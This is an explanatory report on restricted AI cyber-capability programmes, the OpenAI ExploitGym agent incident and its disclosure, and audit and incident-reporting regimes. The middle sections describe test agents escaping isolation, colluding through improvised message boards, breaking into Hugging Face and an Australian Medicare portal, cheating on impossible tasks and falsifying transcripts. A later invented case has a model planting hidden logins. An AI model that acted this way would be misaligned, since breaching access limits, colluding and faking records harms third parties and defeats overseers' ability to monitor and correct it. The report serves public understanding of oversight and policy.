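The interval was short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, also restricted, passed Mythos 5 on one security benchmark within weeks, scoring 85.6 per cent to its 83.8, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. By early autumn anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was weaker than Mythos Preview at complete attacks but close to it at building Chrome exploits. The first partners had a lead of about five months in that one skill. At the repair rate imagined above, a partner with 200 flaws would have fixed roughly half of them in that time.

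Half is still much better than none, and the partners could start with the most dangerous. But a head start is most useful if many organisations share it, and each new member adds to the risk that a criminal gets access. Suppose each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of letting a criminal use its account. The chance of at least one failure in a month is then about 5 per cent with 50 members, 18 per cent with 200 and over 99 per cent with 5,000. A programme the size of Daybreak therefore has to depend mainly on spotting misuse quickly, because some members will be careless or dishonest however strictly it checks them.

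### Who counts as trusted

The first complaint about these programmes is favouritism. In April, a large bank could scan its systems with Mythos Preview but a small one could not. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, worries more about the volunteers who maintain free software. Large companies rely on their work, but these volunteers have no security budget and now receive large numbers of reports from other people's AI tools.

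Both companies have responded with subsidies. Anthropic created a $35 million fund for open-source security in August, and OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised Daybreak access over six months to groups such as community banks, local governments and open-source maintainers. Most of this is credit for using the companies' own models. It helps volunteers find more flaws, and perhaps draft repairs, but doesn't pay them for the time they spend checking both.

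Foreign users have a deeper problem, because their access can depend on the US government. The June order did not affect Anthropic's older models, but it came only ten days after the company had announced partners in more than 15 countries. The US government now also routinely helps decide who gets some kinds of access. If a European grid operator wants Specialized Access to test its own network, the US government takes part in the review. The operator would have to describe its most sensitive work to a foreign state and then depend on that state's goodwill.

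The companies' own discretion is troubling in a more ordinary way, because they earn money from the markets they police. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards security tools as an important source of income. Anthropic sells a code scanner that runs on Mythos. Security firms that want to build Mythos into their own products need Anthropic's approval for each one, and Anthropic does not yet accept any product that lets customers give the model instructions. That rule has a sound safety reason, since such a product could pass the restricted skills on to anyone. But it also limits what Anthropic's competitors can sell, and they cannot verify whether safety or commercial advantage matters more to the company.

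### Criteria, deadlines and appeals

A testing firm can now compare itself with Anthropic's published criteria before it applies and, if the company refuses it, see which proof was missing. Nobody outside Project Glasswing could do that in April. However, Anthropic warns that a firm may meet all the criteria and still be refused. Requiring a written reason for each refusal would largely solve this problem. Publishing the number of refusals, by country and type of applicant, would let outsiders look for favouritism without identifying any applicant.

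Deadlines could apply to the restriction as well as to the application. A developer might have to renew its case for withholding a skill every six months, taking account of what people can download by then. If an open model has the same skill, keeping it from honest users protects very little. A government order could lapse after, say, ten days unless officials put their evidence in writing. In June, officials at first gave Anthropic only verbal evidence. This rule would have forced them to put it in writing or let the order lapse more than a week earlier.

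Appeals are hardest to arrange. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the second application, and it reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion". In its June statement, the company accepted that government officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Users could reasonably ask Anthropic to meet this higher standard in its own decisions about access.

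A criminal must not keep access during an appeal. The developer could suspend an account immediately and send the case to an outside reviewer within a few days. The reviewer might have to see the evidence in private, because a full explanation would teach attackers how to avoid detection. This process would help someone whom the developer had cut off by mistake, but it would not have helped the programmer in Toronto, because Anthropic's reviewer could not overrule the Commerce Department. She would have needed a court, or a law that gave customers as well as companies the right to challenge an order.

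## The Hugging Face breach: how a closed developer's failure became known

The limits that programmes such as Daybreak place on the use of a closed model apply to customers but not to its developer. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped from an isolated part of the company's network and then broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

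Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must exploit a specific flaw in a program, and the test's creators estimate that this is impossible in 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks. Two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later examined what the agents did. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

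### Who knew what, and when

Much of this timeline comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

| 2026 | Inside OpenAI | Outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing public |
| **27 June** | Security staff trace a warning to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop | Nothing public |
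| **5–7 July** | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server, rebuild it and resume testing | The maker of the server's software learns of the flaw |
| **11–13 July** | Staff do not detect the attack | Hugging Face detects the intruder and shuts it out |
| **16–17 July** | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents but does not know whose they are |
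| **19–20 July** | A new warning leads staff to evidence against their own agents | Hugging Face learns of it from OpenAI |
| **21 July** | OpenAI publishes its first account | The public learns who was responsible |
| **26 August** | OpenAI publishes its technical report | METR and Redwood publish theirs |

The staff who investigated the warning in June knew that the agents had built a message board. But when OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's failure looks more like the lost memo before Three Mile Island than like Soviet officials' decision to keep warnings from reactor operators. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on.

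OpenAI discovered its part in the attack almost by accident. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records, so it might eventually have traced the attack without help. That same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker as unidentified.

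OpenAI (2026) published its first account a day later, which was fast, but parts of it were wrong or incomplete. OpenAI called the main model "pre-release", then said a week later that it had never meant to release the model. It thought the agents had been after the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI also wrote that its own security team had found the activity. The team did respond to a warning on 19 July, but it was about a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, and Hugging Face had caught the intruder six days earlier.

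### Why Hugging Face used an open model

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that closed models blocked the company's investigation because the record of the attack was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. Hugging Face had to rely on GLM-5.2 instead.

Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the record also never left its network.

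METR's investigators later ran into similar safeguards while working in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI switched the safeguards off, which METR called crucial to its work. Hugging Face had no such arrangement in July, and OpenAI let the company into a programme for trusted defenders only after the attack.

This is good evidence that defenders should have a capable model they control, and should test it before they need it. It does not show that the model had to be open, since a closed model without the filters might have worked as well. One investigation also does not show that open weights help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face had servers and specialists that a small business would lack. It also makes its money from open models, but it still wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

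The owner of the model used in the attack had turned off its safeguards. Hugging Face had guessed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an open one without restrictions. Neither stricter checks on customers nor a ban on open weights would have made a difference.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate, and reached an agreement with them on 29 July. It covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which OpenAI had added. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR had recently set out what a thorough investigation of this kind would need, in a proposal that The Decoder summarised. It got some of it:

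| What METR says a thorough investigation needs | What it got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that did most of the damage |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
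| A search of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because the agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training |

The agreement also did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, how far the breach had spread, how well OpenAI had investigated it, or whether its planned repairs would work. The investigators could not examine the message boards of May or the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and could not vouch for it.

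The investigators could still check some of what OpenAI gave them. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set. They then took 100 random messages from the message board and looked in the larger set for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in the set produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. So OpenAI could hardly have withheld the transcripts of a large group of agents without also removing their messages from the board.

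The records were not fully reliable. Agents had falsified parts of at least 7 per cent of the transcripts to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out others that were harder to detect.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. It made mistakes and tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. METR could not rule out that it had lied, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR was relying mainly on a tool that belonged to the company it was investigating, whereas the British physicists who checked the Soviet tokamak in 1969 had brought their own laser.

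OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from cuts METR had marked. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its wording, though not its main conclusions.

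That admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows how much influence a company has over investigators who need its permission to come back. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the Redwood member's own summary, calls the arrangement an "excellent precedent". It is an excellent precedent for giving outsiders raw records during an investigation, but a much weaker one for judging a company's safety management, because the investigators had agreed not to judge it.

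### What OpenAI stopped and changed

OpenAI had paused some tests after agents took over its server in early July, but only for a couple of days. After 20 July it blocked ExploitGym, and by 23 July it had shut down all known work on the research model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and any models derived from it. Staff found one more version of the model still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI said it would restart work case by case, under tighter restrictions.

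Nobody could have locked the model away if its weights had been open. But locking it away also prevented METR from running it, so outsiders cannot test whether OpenAI's explanation of the model's behaviour is right.

OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring of the reasoning that agents write out as they work. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and they are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI claims that this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the claim, and METR's agreement did not cover the repairs. A faster alarm would not have been enough in June, when a warning reached the staff on duty and they let the test continue.

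### The Medicare portal

After the breach, OpenAI searched its records of earlier tests and training for similar behaviour. It found that on 18 June an agent had broken into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent had been researching health spending and, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, got around a block on some of the portal's information. It reached internal file names and unpublished statistics, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records. The Australian government called the impact "relatively minor".

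The delay caused more anger than the damage did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an address the public can use to report security flaws.

Staff at the agency read the email the next day. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The portal therefore stayed open for at least 34 days after OpenAI knew about the flaw, and for 29 of those days OpenAI had told nobody at the agency.

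Australian officials were not especially quick or open either. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. The agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public in late September, and the government released the emails on 23 November, after a senator asked for them.

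OpenAI first said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that OpenAI had wanted to understand more before it spoke to the organisations affected (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Asked why the company had not gone directly to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical people to contact (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

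Checking the facts is a poor reason for waiting a month, though it might justify a few days' delay, since a false alarm would waste the agency's time. The agency could have started checking its own records at once, and it needed only a few days to confirm the flaw.

Jo Briskey, who chaired the inquiry, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and Albanese objected to both the delay and the form of the notice. Kwon apologised and said the company's response had not been good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes that Altman had declined to appear himself.

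Kwon said OpenAI would now notify organisations even if it did not fully understand what had happened. The week before, it had reported another breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, but the public has only the company's word for that.

### If no outside company had been harmed

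If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the public would probably not have learned in July what they had done, and perhaps would never have learned. The agents had been using message boards since May and had taken over an internal server in June. OpenAI told the maker of the server's software about the flaw, but the public heard about these events only in August, as background to the attack on Hugging Face. Developers usually describe what went wrong in testing when they release a model, but OpenAI never intended to release this one.

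OpenAI's handling of another incident supports the same conclusion. Its agents had hijacked a German wiki, and the company discussed this publicly only after Reuters had reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI then conceded that it needed to disclose more. Fortune (2026) noted that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The European Commission had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh told SBS News, "We're relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening" (*'Literally terrifying'*).

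OpenAI deserves some credit. The warning of 19 July came from its own monitoring, and it contacted Hugging Face before it knew its agents were to blame. In Australia, it reported a breach that the victim had not noticed. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" otherwise. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

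But OpenAI found the Australian breach through a review it began because of Hugging Face. Hugging Face had noticed the intruder within days and chose to announce the attack before it knew who was responsible. If the agents had broken only into organisations that monitored their systems as loosely as the Medicare portal's operators did, OpenAI would have had much less reason to investigate.

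## Audits, evaluators and disclosure laws: closed models under inspection

The public learned about OpenAI's escaped agents because the agents attacked a company that noticed and disclosed the attack. Several newer laws and promises are meant to make such discoveries depend less on luck. They let a developer keep its weights private but bring in outsiders to examine its models or its safety practices. In an *external audit*, a body the developer does not control examines those practices.

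The arrangements give outsiders very different powers:

| | Who inspects | What they may see | What the public gets | Who pays | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | The European Commission's AI Office | Documents and the model itself | A summary of the training data | The EU, for its own tests | Orders, fines or a recall |
| **Illinois SB 315** | An auditor the developer hires | Whatever the audit reasonably requires | A summary and a redacted report | The developer | Fines |
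| **White House testing** | Federal agencies | The model, for up to 30 days before release | Nothing so far | The government | Nothing compulsory |
| **White House accord** | A company team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Whatever the company agrees to show | No required report | The company | The committee sees to repairs |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Outsiders working inside the company | Depends on their agreement | Depends on their agreement | Depends on their agreement | The company decides |

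### What companies already disclose

In the annual Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues score each company on 100 indicators covering how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. A company can submit its own report. If it doesn't, the researchers search its public documents.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. That year xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored only 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and the effects of their models after release.

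Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. In 2025 the researchers added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a developer that publishes ten weak safety tests will score higher than one that keeps a hundred strong ones secret. The researchers also can't confirm most of what companies publish without access to internal records. Lawmakers in Illinois have tried to address this problem. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes their law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification.

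### The EU AI Act

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider must document its model for the authorities and companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

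The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and order corrections. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The Office also needs people to report possible violations. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for insiders, such as engineers and contractors, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. Ordinary users have a general complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers.

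The Act partly exempts open-source models. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a free licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The provider then need not prepare the technical documents, since outsiders can examine the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary, which is sensible because weights reveal little about the training data.

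The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Developers often train large models on more than that, so K3 probably falls under the full rules. The Commission's guidelines also exclude licences that require big users to get separate permission, as Muse Spark Open's does. The exemption therefore mainly helps smaller models whose licences impose few conditions.

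Applying the full rules to an open-weight model has limits too. The AI Office could order Moonshot to withdraw K3 from the European market, but it could not recall privately held copies.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first American state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The audits apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. By the same rule of thumb, Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach it, so a near-frontier open model may fall outside the Illinois law.

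From 2028, large developers must publish a framework for handling *catastrophic risk*, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sets out how the yearly audit works:

1. The developer hires an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
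2. The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer may forbid copying and make the auditor read documents on its premises.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, assesses its internal controls and discloses conflicts of interest.
4. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe and justify what it removes.

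National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says that state officials receive the full reports, but the text the Illinois Senate passed gives them only redacted copies, even when they request a report.

A bad report does not stop a company from selling its model. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These amounts are small for a company with billions in revenue, and the damage to its reputation might cost it more.

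The audit mostly checks whether a company has kept its own promises. If the company promises in its framework to run 200 tests before each release, the auditor can confirm that staff ran them. The company may have complied even if all 200 were too easy. The state can also fine a company for breaking its framework, which gives the company a reason to promise little.

### Incident reports in three states

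Illinois developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. California's law, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days for an ordinary report. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 with a 72-hour limit. It also requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement, and Illinois will require a similar one. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, so their rules may become a national standard in practice.

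Under Illinois's narrow definition, most events count as incidents only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the harm reaches the catastrophic level. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have qualified, but the attack on Hugging Face might have, since some of the agents had falsified records of their work.

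Another provision could have revealed trouble earlier in that case. It requires large developers to send Illinois a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including models they never intend to release.

### White House testing before release

President Trump took a lighter approach in an executive order on 2 June 2026. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that he asked companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

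A classified test of models' hacking skills determines which ones the programme covers, and the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* says that the government may help participating developers choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this role against companies they dislike.

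The order sets no formal consequence for a bad result. But ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export controls to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials therefore have other ways to act on a result that worries them, and a company might reasonably doubt that the testing is voluntary.

*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House finished the testing framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the measurements or a start date. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials had discussed it with leading companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. Similarly, companies could read the Energy Department's reactor rules before anyone else.

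At that meeting, officials also said they would not test open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the exemption covers American models, and *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) reports that it also covers Chinese ones. Both articles rely on unnamed sources.

There is a practical case for exempting Chinese models from pre-release testing, because the White House cannot make Moonshot or Z.ai submit their models, and American agencies can test the weights once they are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3. The case is much weaker for American developers, who could submit their models in advance. The exemption removes pre-release testing where it matters most, for models whose release nobody can undo.

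### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It has four layers, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

- **Controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
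- **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and get problems repaired.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent checks the controls as well.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive both sets of findings and see that the company acts on them.

The accord could have helped at OpenAI, where staff saw warning signs that never reached the leaders responsible. A committee is more likely to learn of problems if an outside auditor reports to it directly. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". There is no common auditor or testing method, and the four layers do not require a company to tell the government or the public what its auditor found.

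### Evaluators inside the company

Two and a half weeks before the accord, Dario Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator who works inside a company can learn things a yearly auditor would miss. METR and Redwood reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, two months after OpenAI staff first saw the agents' message board. An embedded evaluator might have heard about the board the week staff first saw it and asked why isolated agents could talk to one another.

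No law sets the terms of these arrangements, so each company and its evaluators have to agree on what the evaluators may see and publish, who pays them, and whether the company can end their access. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at power plants. The government pays them, and a plant's owner cannot send them away.

Illinois could give the promise some legal force. If a company includes the promise in the framework it must publish from 2028, the state's attorney general can fine the company for breaking it.

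### One fault under each arrangement

Suppose that on 6 March 2028, engineers at a large American developer discover a fault in its closed model. When customers let the model manage their computers, it sometimes creates a hidden login so that it can return to unfinished work. Criminals have used one of these logins to copy patient records from a hospital in Lyon, but nobody has been hurt.

The developer has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and the White House accord, and has embedded evaluators. If everyone keeps to the rules, the news might travel like this:

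| | Who learns of the fault | How soon | Who could order a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | The AI Office | About five days, if the breach counts as serious | The AI Office |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Perhaps the auditor, then readers of the redacted report | Probably months | Nobody; the attorney general can only seek a fine |
| **White House testing** | Perhaps nobody, since the tests took place before release | – | Nobody, under the June order |
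| **White House accord** | The internal team, the outside auditor and the board committee | Days for the team, perhaps months for the auditor | The board committee |
| **Embedded evaluators** | The evaluators | Possibly the same day | The company's managers |

The theft does not meet the Illinois definition of a critical safety incident. It has injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and the model hid the login from a customer, not from its developer. If the auditor finishes in November, the public might read about the fault in December, but only if the auditor includes it and the developer does not redact it.

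The other customers with hidden logins most need a warning. Among these bodies, only the AI Office could compel the developer to warn them. The evaluators could urge the developer to do so, but their contract might forbid them to contact customers themselves.

If the developer had found the fault in a research model it never planned to sell, the AI Office's authority would be less certain, because the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market. The embedded evaluators might then be the only outsiders who knew about the fault.

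### Can a company choose its own auditor?

A developer that hires its auditor can replace one it finds too strict. SB 315 bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. There are also few qualified auditors, and some may have worked for the companies they would audit or may depend on those companies for free access to their models.

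Audits of company accounts have the same problem. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Illinois has no equivalent for AI auditors. A state could keep a list of approved auditors and assign one to each developer. The developer would still have to pay the auditor but could not choose it.

TechNet, an industry group, objected instead that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations". It has a point, because accountants have detailed common standards and AI auditors mostly don't. But many audit questions are factual, such as whether a company ran a promised test or told its board about a failure. Standards for the harder questions may develop only once auditors have to answer them.

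### Secret findings

Under SB 315, the developer decides what to remove from the public report, and the state's freedom-of-information law does not cover incident reports or unredacted audits. A company could redact an embarrassing failure by calling it a trade secret. It would have to justify the redaction in general terms and keep the full report until five years after the model is withdrawn, but officials might struggle to challenge a passage they had not seen.

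INPO's reviews of nuclear plants suggest that findings can lead to repairs even when they are kept private, but a government regulator also inspected those plants. Illinois could come closer to that arrangement by letting a few cleared officials read every audit in full.

Secrecy about the tests is harder to defend than secrecy about the findings. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the White House had shown its framework to only a few companies, according to *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Some test questions must stay secret so that developers can't train models on them, but the government could still publish who runs the tests, what kinds of danger they cover and how many models it has tested.

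### Expertise and speed

AI companies can pay specialists far more than most governments can. In Illinois, the reports will go to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, which will need staff who can judge them. The law lets the agency charge large developers for its costs, so a shortage of money may be temporary.

The EU has appointed a scientific adviser to support testing, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the EU is building its own secure test environments. These would let EU staff repeat a company's tests instead of relying on the company's figures.

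Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, argued that regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. That could be true of a rule that named particular tests or techniques, but it is much less convincing for a duty to report a break-in within 72 hours, which will make just as much sense for next year's models.

OpenAI has asked for more than the White House requires. On the day Trump signed the June order, the company called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models, independent audits and whistleblower protection. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that such rules would also favour large companies, which can afford them.

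### Disclosure that helps attackers

Criminals could use an audit report to find weaknesses in a company's defences. In the invented case, a public notice on 6 March that explained how to find the hidden logins would endanger every affected customer. The developer could instead immediately warn the authorities and those customers in private, then publish the details after they had closed the logins.

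This objection justifies a delay and some redactions, but it applies to little of what companies currently withhold. Publishing how often a company missed its own safety deadlines, for example, would rarely help someone break into a hospital.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some covered model security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Companies also do badly on training data in the transparency index.

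On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The Commission does not appear to have recalled a model or fined a provider under these powers so far. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct faults than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

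Illinois will have no audits to enforce until 2028. The federal framework for testing models is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how many models the government has tested or whether any developer changed a model because of the results.
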